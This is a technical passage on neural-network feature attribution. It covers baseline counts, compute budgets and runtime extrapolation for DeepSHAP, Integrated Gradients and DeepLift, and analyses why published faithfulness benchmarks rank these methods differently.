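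### How many baselines

In DeepSHAP, the number of baselines plays a similar role to the number of steps, but the error is random. Each baseline gives feature $i$ a slightly different score. If these scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ and the baselines are independent random draws, the average over $K$ of them has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many baselines. With $\sigma_i = 2$, the error is 0.2 with 100 baselines and 0.1 with 400. A user can estimate $\sigma_i$ from a single run by looking at the scores for each baseline before averaging them. The formula assumes an archive much larger than $K$. Using every example in the archive removes DeepSHAP's sampling error but not the bias from DeepLift's rules.

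In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how the number of baselines affects the variance of results from SHAP's DeepExplainer, using a small network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 different sets of baselines at each size they tested, from 100 to 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 baselines should cut the variance to a tenth. For age it fell from 153.3 to 11.2, slightly more than expected, and for heart rate from 26.7 to 5.2, rather less than expected.

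Rankings stabilised more slowly as the number of baselines grew. Yuan and colleagues divided the ranked variables into quarters and measured how much each quarter's variables overlapped between pairs of runs. The average overlap rose from 0.868 with 100 baselines to 0.924 with 1,000. On a stricter measure, which counts pairs of neighbouring variables in the same order, agreement rose from 0.432 to only 0.644. The most and least important variables had the most stable positions. The study used one dataset and one network, and it measured the stability of the scores rather than their faithfulness.

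These rankings were unstable even though each one summed the scores of 13,476 patients. Every patient in a run shared the same baselines, so an unlucky draw pushed many of the scores in the same direction, and averaging over more patients could not remove the error. Drawing new baselines for each patient would let much of the error cancel out without adding any pairs.

Yuan and colleagues recommend a pilot run with 100 baselines to estimate how long a larger set would take. Because time grows in proportion to $K$, 1,000 baselines should take about ten times as long. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) found DeepExplainer prohibitively slow once both the explained set and the baseline set were large enough to represent the data, so it averaged over repeated smaller runs. Averaging ten independent runs with 100 baselines each gives the same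 sampling error as one run with 1,000 and takes about as long, but it needs less memory and shows how much the scores vary.

### Choosing representative baselines

A well-chosen set of baselines can represent the archive better than a random set of the same size. A common way to choose them is to group similar examples with k-means clustering and use the centre of each group, weighted by the group's size. For example, if a feature scores 1 against a group with 90% of the archive and 5 against a group with the other 10%, its average over the archive is 1.4, but an unweighted average over the two centres is 3. A centre can also be an unrealistic mixture of the examples in its group, in which case a real example near the centre is a safer baseline.

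A method that always picks similar baselines will produce stable scores even if those scores are wrong for the archive as a whole. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats stability and agreement with the full background separately. It compares random, clustered, stratified and compressed samples of 100 baselines, but uses two slower SHAP methods instead of DeepSHAP.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses clustering for a different purpose, which is to divide patients into eight groups by age and sex. These groups supply sets of baselines, such as the older men mentioned earlier. Scores should vary less when the baselines are similar, so fewer baselines should be needed. In a removal test on older men, baselines from the same group did much better than baselines from the general population, but the test favoured them because it replaced features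 with the average values of older men.

### One gradient per baseline

Averaging Integrated Gradients over $K$ baselines with $m$ steps each takes $m \times K$ passes per input. Expected gradients avoids the multiplication by taking only one gradient for each baseline, at a random point on the line to the input:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(x_i - x_i^{(k)}\right) \frac{\partial f\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha_k (x - x^{(k)})\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

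Each $\alpha_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Captum's version, GradientSHAP, can also add random noise to the input. This method takes about half as much computation as DeepSHAP with the same baselines. With 100 baselines, it takes 100 passes per input, compared with 5,000 for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps per baseline.

The result is correct on average but noisier, because both the baseline and the position on the line are random. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the scores between baselines and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance along a line. With a budget of $S$ gradients, the two approaches have variances of about

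$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{S} \quad \text{(one per baseline)}, \qquad \frac{m\,\sigma_b^2}{S} \quad \text{(}m\text{ per baseline)}$$

if $m$ steps are enough for an accurate integral. For the second feature of network $B$, with baselines drawn from (0, 0) and (1, 0), $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/36 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 17/18. One gradient per baseline is then better than 50, but ten per baseline is better than one. When the baselines matter more than they do here, the balance shifts towards using each only once.

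Too few random draws can make GradientSHAP look unstable. Mercier and colleagues measured how much the attributions changed when they altered the input slightly. GradientSHAP scored between 0.66 and 1.04 on the six datasets, while Integrated Gradients scored between 0.04 and 0.21. Much of the difference probably comes from GradientSHAP's new random draws in each run, which would change its attributions even if the input stayed the same.

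### A runtime of $10^{91}$ seconds

One published table makes DeepSHAP look impossible to run on a large dataset. Ansari, Gall and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring properties of dust in supernovae with neural networks*, trained a network to estimate the amount, temperature and composition of dust around exploding stars. Its 38 inputs were mostly brightness values in James Webb Space Telescope filters. Computing Shapley values with SHAP's version of DeepLift took 347 seconds on a laptop for 1% of the data, and they estimated that all of it would take $1.4 \times 10^{91}$ seconds.

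The percentage applies to both the 193,536 training examples that supplied the baselines and the 49,850 validation examples that supplied the inputs to explain. The 1% row pairs about 1,935 baselines with about 499 inputs. Doubling the percentage doubles both numbers and quadruples the number of pairs. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the others follow from the sizes of the sets.

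| Share of both sets | Measured time | Pairs | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 s | 9,600 | 0.73 ms |
| 0.2% | 14.7 s | 38,600 | 0.38 ms |
| 0.5% | 86.5 s | 241,000 | 0.36 ms |
| 1% | 347 s | 965,000 | 0.36 ms |
| about 2% | 3,041 s | 5,000,000 | 0.61 ms |

From 0.2% to 1%, the time per pair is almost constant, as the formula $n \times K$ predicts. The smallest run was slower per pair, probably because of a fixed start-up time. Using both sets in full would involve 10,000 times as many pairs as the 1% row and take 3.47 million seconds, or about 40 days.

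The last row, labelled "about 2%", took longer than predicted. It is presumably the main analysis by Ansari and colleagues, which used 5,000 baselines and 1,000 inputs. That is 5.2 times as many pairs as in the 1% row, so the run should have taken about 1,800 seconds, but it took 3,041. If the row instead used exactly 2% of both sets, it should have taken only 1,388 seconds. The paper gives no reason for the extra time. The laptop may have slowed down as it heated up, or the larger set of baselines may have used its memory less efficiently.

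Ansari and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the five times, the last of which makes it rise steeply. The curve passes close to all five points, but it has three adjustable parameters and implies a runtime of −8 seconds for no data. Nothing in the algorithm grows exponentially with the number of examples. At the slower rate of the last row, the full calculation would take about 68 days. Even if the time per pair kept rising as steeply as between the last two rows, following a power law, the total would be about two years.

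When $K$ stays fixed, the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so explaining all 49,850 validation examples with 1,000 baselines would take between five and eight and a half hours at the two measured rates. A pilot used for extrapolation should measure separately how the time changes with the number of inputs and with the number of baselines. It should also include at least one run large enough to show whether the time per input-baseline pair stays constant.

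### Comparing methods at equal compute

Published comparisons often use each method's usual settings, which can differ in compute by a factor of a hundred. One way to make the methods comparable is to give each the same compute budget, such as 200 passes per input.

| Method | Settings for about 200 passes per input |
|---|---|
| DeepLift, one baseline | Uses only 2 passes |
| DeepSHAP | 100 baselines |
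| Integrated Gradients, one baseline | 200 steps |
| Integrated Gradients, four baselines | 50 steps each |
| Expected gradients | 200 baselines, one gradient each |

DeepLift can use extra compute only by adding baselines, which turns it into DeepSHAP. It therefore makes more sense to plot faithfulness against several amounts of compute than to compare the methods at one, because the right choice between a method that does well with 2 passes and one that does better with 200 depends on the user.

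Comparing the methods on the same 100 baselines tests which rule divides the output best, but Integrated Gradients may then need 5,000 passes per input. To test which method makes the best use of limited computing time, researchers can instead give each one 200 passes. They should state which comparison they made, and ideally report both.

Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, show why comparisons need to account for the number of paths each method uses. Their method, SIGMA, makes random changes to the image that lower the network's confidence, and adds up the gradients until the confidence falls below 1%. They averaged seven such paths and compared the result with Integrated Gradients on a single path of 200 steps. SIGMA's maps were less noisy and did better in an insertion test on the example they show. But averaging itself makes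 maps smoother, as they acknowledge, and the Integrated Gradients maps were not averaged.

Each SIGMA iteration needs two forward runs to choose a direction and one pass, a forward and a backward run, to get the gradient. A backward run takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward run, so an iteration takes about as much as 1.7 passes. Seven paths together stay below 200 passes only if they average fewer than about 17 iterations each. A fairer comparison would give Integrated Gradients seven baselines and the same total number of passes.

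A difference in speed is also a legitimate result if the methods reach similar scores. In a test on credit data, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gave every method the same 1,000 inputs and 100 baselines, but not the same amount of compute. The extended version of DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than the best methods that treat the model as a black box, and its removal results were competitive with theirs.

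The perturbation test can take more compute than the attributions. Removing features in 20 steps in both orders takes 40 forward runs per input, or about 13 passes, more than six times as many as DeepLift takes. Measuring infidelity with 640 random perturbations, as Iselborn and colleagues did for images, takes about 213 passes, slightly more than DeepSHAP with 100 baselines. Mercier and colleagues evaluated only 100 recordings per dataset because of the computational effort.

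In infidelity and sensitivity-n, the random perturbations don't depend on the attributions, so the tester can run the network on them once and use the outputs to compare all the methods. Using the same perturbations for every method also makes the comparison more precise. Ranked removal needs new runs for each method, because the order of removal depends on the method's attributions.

The number of forward runs needed for ranked removal also grows in proportion to $d$ if the tester removes features one at a time. For a photograph with 50,176 pixels, removing them in both orders takes 100,352 forward runs, equivalent to about 33,000 passes. Cutting Integrated Gradients from 200 steps to 50 would save 150 passes per photograph, while removing the pixels in 20 groups would save nearly all of the 33,000.

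## What published comparisons found, and why their rankings disagree

Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and DeepSHAP usually do better than the plain gradient on images and similar data when a test removes features in ranked order. Published comparisons disagree about which of the three is best, and the ranking can reverse within one study when only the metric changes.

### Against the plain gradient

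In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained three-dimensional convolutional networks to tell from a brain scan what a person was doing or feeling. One dataset had 44 people making five kinds of movement, another had 44 people looking at four kinds of picture, and a third had 58 people who felt heat on the arm or thought about a former partner. They trained ten networks per dataset, each with its own random seed and split of the training data. Average accuracies were 96%, 78% and 89%, respectively.

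The test zeroed the highest-scoring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and recorded what share had to be zeroed before accuracy fell to chance. Integrated Gradients averaged its scores over two baselines, all zeros and the data mean, while DeepSHAP used 50 randomly drawn scans. With all three methods, accuracy fell to chance after fewer voxels were zeroed than with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or two other gradient methods. Thomas and colleagues used a Bayesian regression to compare each method with DeepLift, and counted a difference only if its 94% interval excluded zero. They class all three methods as faithful and do not say which did best on this test.

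The three methods may have outperformed the plain gradient in large part because of the form of their scores. Gradient times input, a much cruder method, also counted as faithful, which fits Iselborn and colleagues' finding that removal tests favour contributions over slopes. Keeping the signs of their scores gave the three methods a further advantage on this test, since the plain gradient used absolute values.

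Thomas and colleagues ran two sanity checks, comparing each method's maps for the real network with its maps for a network with random weights and for one trained on shuffled labels. If a method depends on the network, its maps should differ. Only DeepSHAP did well on both checks, meaning that its maps changed clearly more than DeepLift's. A likely reason is that DeepLift and Integrated Gradients multiply by the input's difference from a fixed baseline. That difference is the same for every network, so its outline appears in every map. DeepSHAP weakens the outline by averaging over 50 baselines. But choosing baselines at random can also make maps differ, whatever the network, so a fair version of the check would use the same 50 baseline scans for both networks.

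They recommend DeepSHAP for understanding the network, DeepLift if computation is a concern, and Integrated Gradients if DeepLift is hard to implement. Only DeepLift clearly saves computation here. By the counts in the previous section, DeepSHAP with 50 baselines needs about 100 passes per scan, as does Integrated Gradients with two baselines and Captum's default of 50 steps.

The gradient methods that did worse on removal tests agreed better with standard analyses of brain activity. Thomas and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, so a network can work without using many of the voxels that respond to the task, and a faithful map would leave those voxels out.

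### Which of the three comes first

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison called LATEC. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. It uses three datasets and three architectures for each of three data types: images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points). The table gives each method's average rank over the 11 faithfulness metrics, where lower is better.

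| Data | Methods ranked | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Volumes | 17 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

DeepSHAP has the best average of all 17 methods on images, but comes last of the three on volumes and point clouds.

A comparison on text put Integrated Gradients ahead. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, explained a model based on RoBERTa, a transformer for language, that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They used 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. Their two measures rank words by absolute score:

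$$C_q = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top } q})|, \qquad S_q = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{only top } q})|$$

Comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the top fraction $q$ of the words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after keeping only those words, and should be small. DeepLift and GradientSHAP did worse than Integrated Gradients on both measures in all four datasets. The comparison did not include DeepSHAP. Integrated Gradients took about ten times as long as DeepLift, at 0.454 seconds per short tweet compared with 0.046 seconds.

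In a later comparison from 2025, the methods' ranking depended on the task. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict attributions directly and compared it with existing methods on 12 tasks, using ten faithfulness metrics. They ranked 15 methods on images and nine on text and tabular data. In the table of average ranks below, DeiT is a transformer for images, while EfficientNet and ResNet are convolutional networks.

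| Data | Model | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | DeiT | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | EfficientNet | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | 5.4 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 3.3 | 6.1 | – |
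| Film reviews | Transformer | 5.6 | 6.4 | – |
| News | LSTM | 4.9 | 7.9 | – |
| News | Transformer | 5.9 | 5.9 | – |
| Health survey | Small network | 2.8 | 4.4 | – |
| Wholesale customers | Small network | 5.2 | 2.3 | – |

Integrated Gradients ranks ahead of DeepLift on eight tasks, behind it on three and tied with it on one. Each of the three methods ranks first on at least one image task.

### Known answers and changes inside the model

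Two studies used a different standard instead of, or in addition to, removing input features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set an image classifier's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. The background therefore has no effect, while every coloured pixel matters equally and in a known direction, raising the winning colour's probability if it is that colour and lowering it if it is a rival colour.

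They scored each method by the overlap between its map and the known answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored signs, but failed on both the positive and the negative pixels when they scored these separately. It located the relevant pixels but did not reliably show whether they raised or lowered the output. Its maps for a real photograph classifier also mixed positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels of similar colour, though nobody knows the correct scores for those pixels. The cause of the sign errors is unknown, but the target was a softmax probability, so the software's rule for softmax could explain some of them.

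Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution methods on the internal features of a language model, GPT-2 Small. They extracted 32,768 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and attributed the probes' outputs to the features.

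On a linear probe, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same scores to within a millionth, as they mathematically must. The other probe was a network with 116 input features and 32 hidden units. For that network, the comparison used DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP, with 100 baselines, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from the mean of those baselines.

One comparison tested the scores by raising each feature in turn inside GPT-2 and measuring how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution and the change was 0.279 for DeepSHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients. For both methods, the sign of the attribution failed to predict the direction of the change. These low correlations do not depend only on the quality of the attributions, because the attributions explain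 the probe while the test measures effects in GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses.

### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Models and data | Baselines | Test | Result | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2023 | Convolutional networks, three sets of brain scans | Zero and mean for Integrated Gradients, 50 scans for DeepSHAP | Voxels removed until accuracy reaches chance | All three faithful | Ten networks per dataset |
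| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Hand-built colour counter | Black or true background for Integrated Gradients | Overlap with known pixels | DeepSHAP finds location but not sign | No training involved |
| Klein and colleagues, 2024 | Nine architectures, nine vision datasets | Settings tuned by eye | 11 metrics | DeepSHAP first on images, DeepLift on volumes and point clouds | Nine model-dataset pairs per data type |
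| Aghababaei and colleagues, 2025 | One RoBERTa model, four text datasets | Zero for Integrated Gradients, reference settings for DeepLift | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Integrated Gradients ahead of DeepLift | One network |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 12 tasks on images, text and tables | Zero for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift | Ten metrics | Order varies by task | One network per task |
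| Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026 | Two probes on GPT-2 features | 100 examples for DeepSHAP, their mean for Integrated Gradients | Features raised inside GPT-2 | Nearly equal scores | Ten random draws of features |

The studies in the table differ in architecture, metric, baselines and settings, any of which may explain why their rankings disagree. Some of the differences in rank may also be due to chance.

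### Architecture and metric

LATEC and DeepFaith both use ImageNet, the same retinal scans, and the same three image architectures. LATEC also uses a set of satellite and aerial images. Across DeepFaith's six image tasks, the average ranks are 6.5 for Integrated Gradients, 7.3 for DeepLift and 7.6 for DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP is last of the three in DeepFaith but first in LATEC, so the choice of architectures can't be the main reason their rankings disagree.

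The choice of metrics explains part of the conflict. Averaged over only the eight metrics used in both studies, LATEC's image ranks are 6.0 for Integrated Gradients, 7.4 for DeepLift and 4.6 for DeepSHAP. Integrated Gradients now leads DeepLift, as in DeepFaith, and their tie in LATEC came from the three other metrics. DeepSHAP still comes first, so something else must explain why its position differs between the two studies.

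Two metrics can rank the same pair of methods in opposite orders. In Guo and colleagues' scores for EfficientNet on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients ranks second of 15 methods on deletion (removing the most relevant features first) and joint last on insertion, while DeepLift ranks 11th on deletion and second on insertion. Integrated Gradients beats DeepLift on six of the ten metrics for this task, yet its average rank is slightly worse, 7.0 against 6.9. The gap between their average ranks depends on how many other methods fall between them on each metric, so adding or dropping a third method can change which one looks better.

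On all four tasks with convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients does better on deletion and DeepLift does better on insertion. With the transformer on retinal scans, the result is reversed. Architecture therefore matters, but its effect depends on the metric. Part of the reason may be how scattered the top-ranked pixels are. Blacking out scattered pixels can ruin an image quickly, but restoring them to a black image may not make it recognisable, so a ranking that puts scattered pixels first does well on deletion and badly on insertion.

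DeepFaith's ten metrics are also not all independent. Region perturbation averages the fall in output during most-relevant-first removal, and deletion averages the output that remains. For the retinal scans with ResNet, the two scores add up to 0.991 for both Integrated Gradients (0.741 + 0.250) and DeepLift (0.683 + 0.308), so either score determines the other. Four of the ten metrics use this removal order, and two others use essentially the reverse order. On ImageNet with ResNet, Integrated Gradients beats DeepLift on six metrics and loses on four, but counting each removal order as one metric ties them at three each.

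Klein and colleagues measured how far the metrics conflict by testing whether their ranks for each method varied less than random ranks would, on each of the nine pairs of image model and dataset. The faithfulness metrics' ranks did so in 67% of cases for DeepSHAP, 33% for Integrated Gradients and 22% for DeepLift. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, then, the metrics usually agreed no better than chance. Integrated Gradients ranks anywhere from first to 13th in LATEC's image results, so a study that uses only one or two metrics could accurately report almost any position for it.

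Zhang and colleagues checked the metrics on the hand-built network, where they knew the correct attributions. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched those attributions, then by each perturbation test, and correlated the two rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one of which responds unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for, as a trained network might.

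| Test | Correlation, predictable network | Correlation, unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion did worst, possibly because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. These correlations are imprecise because so few methods were ranked, and results from one artificial network can't establish which metric to trust elsewhere. But they do show that a metric can lose most of its usefulness when the altered inputs are unlike the network's usual inputs.

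### Baselines

Zhang and colleagues also ran Integrated Gradients with two baselines on images with a very dark grey background, (20, 20, 20). The method passed when the baseline was that grey and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours differ by only 20 brightness levels out of 255.

The pass was partly guaranteed, because using the true background as the baseline gives every background pixel a score of 0. With a black baseline, those pixels can wrongly receive credit. The experiment shows how much the right baseline helps, but real photographs rarely have a background value known to be irrelevant.

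Xie and Al-Moubayed's small network gives a cleaner measurement of the effect, although they didn't present it that way. The two methods they compared were almost equally faithful, but the correlation between their feature rankings was only 0.617. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the difference to the ReLU units. Yet on a network with one hidden layer, the two methods give identical scores if they share a baseline. Apart from a little integration error, the disagreement must therefore come from using 100 separate baselines for one method and their mean for the other, a choice that matters because of the ReLU units.

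Methods with nearly equal faithfulness scores can still give different explanations. Two rankings can each have a correlation of 0.28 with the measured effects but be accurate for different features.

The baselines may also explain why the attributions failed to predict direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences before testing them. For the linear probe, this average is

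$$\Phi_i = w_i \left(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}'_i\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean over the explained sentences and $\bar{x}'_i$ its mean over the baselines. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The averaged scores had a correlation of −0.054 with the signed effects, while the probe's weights $w_i$ had 0.410. Scores for individual sentences kept some information about direction, which fits this explanation.

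Differences in baselines may also explain why DeepSHAP ranks differently in LATEC and DeepFaith. Guo and colleagues used zeros for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, but for DeepSHAP they list only Captum's default parameters. Captum has no default baselines for DeepSHAP, so their description omits the most important setting, which is the set of baselines they used.

### Settings and software

The tenfold difference in runtime on text depends on the number of steps used for Integrated Gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues used 300 because the completeness gap kept shrinking up to about that point, although scores on both faithfulness measures hardly changed above 50. If time is proportional to steps, 50 steps would take about 0.076 seconds, only 1.7 times as long as DeepLift.

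Aghababaei and colleagues also tuned Integrated Gradients more than the other methods. They tried four baselines and several step counts for it on the test datasets, but left DeepLift at its reference settings. This probably isn't the main reason Integrated Gradients led, because the four baselines gave similar results. The software is a more serious possibility, because RoBERTa contains layer normalisation and attention, for which Captum's DeepLift may fall back on ordinary gradients. They report the completeness gap only for Integrated Gradients. The same measurement for DeepLift would show whether they had tested the full method or an incomplete version of it.

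DeepFaith ran Integrated Gradients with only 30 steps on images and 20 on text and tables. Swain and Singhi found large completeness gaps at about 30 steps, so the method may have been at a disadvantage on images.

Some of DeepFaith's published scores also look wrong. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient have identical scores on all ten metrics for the health survey, on nine for one news model, and on eight for the other news model and the wholesale data. Nearly all the remaining differences are tiny and occur on metrics that draw random sets of features, where even identical attributions would get slightly different scores. The two methods should rarely agree this closely, so an error in the code or the tables seems likely. The appendix also repeats the retinal EfficientNet scores under the heading for ImageNet with DeiT, so readers cannot check the average ranks for that task.

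The runtimes vary even more than the ranks. Based on the number of passes, Integrated Gradients should take 10 to 15 times as long as DeepLift in this study, but the measured ratio ranged from 1.1 on the wholesale data to 69 on the news data with a transformer. DeepSHAP took two to six times as long as DeepLift and was always faster than Integrated Gradients. Batching and fixed start-up times probably explain much of the variation.

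### Separating a difference from chance

A simple calculation shows how large a difference in average rank chance can produce. If $M$ independent metrics each put $N$ methods in random order, the difference between two methods' average ranks has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N(N+1)}{6M}}$$

If each metric ranked the methods randomly and independently, the difference between two methods' average ranks would have a standard deviation of 2.0 in DeepFaith's image tasks, which cover 15 methods and ten metrics. No difference among DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP reaches twice that. In LATEC's image ranking, the standard deviation is 2.15, and DeepSHAP leads the other two by 2.6 and 2.7. Overlap between metrics makes chance differences larger than these standard deviations, so the leads are weaker evidence than they appear.

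On DeepFaith's text and table tasks, with nine methods, the standard deviation is 1.22. Three differences between Integrated Gradients and DeepLift are more than twice this value. Integrated Gradients leads on both LSTMs, and DeepLift leads on the wholesale data. Two of these three tasks are among those with the suspicious scores. Across all 12 tasks, the wins split eight to three, and 11 fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time.

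Ranks also don't show how small a difference is. On the health survey, Integrated Gradients has an average rank of 2.8 and DeepLift 4.4, but their scores differ by at most 0.008 on nine of the ten metrics.

Paired differences use the data better than treating each method's scores as a separate sample. Some inputs are easy for every method and others are hard for every method, and subtracting one method's score from the other's on each input removes this shared variation. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The standard error of the difference between their means is 0.028 if the scores are treated as separate samples and 0.009 if they are treated as pairs. A true difference of 0.02 would be fairly clear in the paired analysis but would usually be missed in the unpaired one.

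Klein and colleagues compared methods with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of ranks as independent, although both came from the same 11 image metrics. Comparing the ranks metric by metric shows that DeepSHAP beat DeepLift on nine of the 11. It also shows that the tie between Integrated Gradients and DeepLift depends on one metric. Integrated Gradients ranked higher on seven metrics, but it ranked ten places lower on sufficiency, which cancelled its lead.

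**Repeated training** answers a different question. Explaining more inputs gives a more precise result for one network, but another training run might favour another method. If the difference between two methods varies between networks with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and between inputs with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, then $R$ networks with $n$ different inputs each give a standard error of

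$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{Rn}}$$

If the standard deviation is $\sigma_r = 0.03$ between training runs and $\sigma_x = 0.09$ between inputs, testing one network on 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of 0.030. Testing ten networks on 100 inputs each lowers it to 0.010 for the same number of attributions. Only Thomas and colleagues trained the same architecture repeatedly for their comparison. They tested all ten networks on the same participants, so the repetition accounts for random variation in training but not in who was scanned.

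Xie and Al-Moubayed show how a single random draw can mislead. When they tested 20 randomly drawn features instead of all 116, and raised each feature at every word, DeepSHAP's correlation with the measured effects was −0.298. Over ten such draws it averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.254. A study that stopped after the first draw might have reported that DeepSHAP ranks features backwards. Because about one in 20 tests will look significant by chance, they also corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 70 tests on the small network's repeated draws remained significant. The correlations of 0.279 and 0.278, which use all 116 features, remained significant after their own correction.

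**A random ranking** of features shows what score to expect by chance. Neither LATEC nor DeepFaith includes one, so their ranks show which methods did better than others but not whether any did well. On the health survey data in DeepFaith, all eight existing methods have the same scores, to three decimals, on four metrics. Removing features from the highest-ranked down should have lowered the model's output, but on average it raised it slightly. If random rankings scored the same, the test couldn't distinguish good attributions from bad ones on that model, and if they scored better, all eight methods would have failed.
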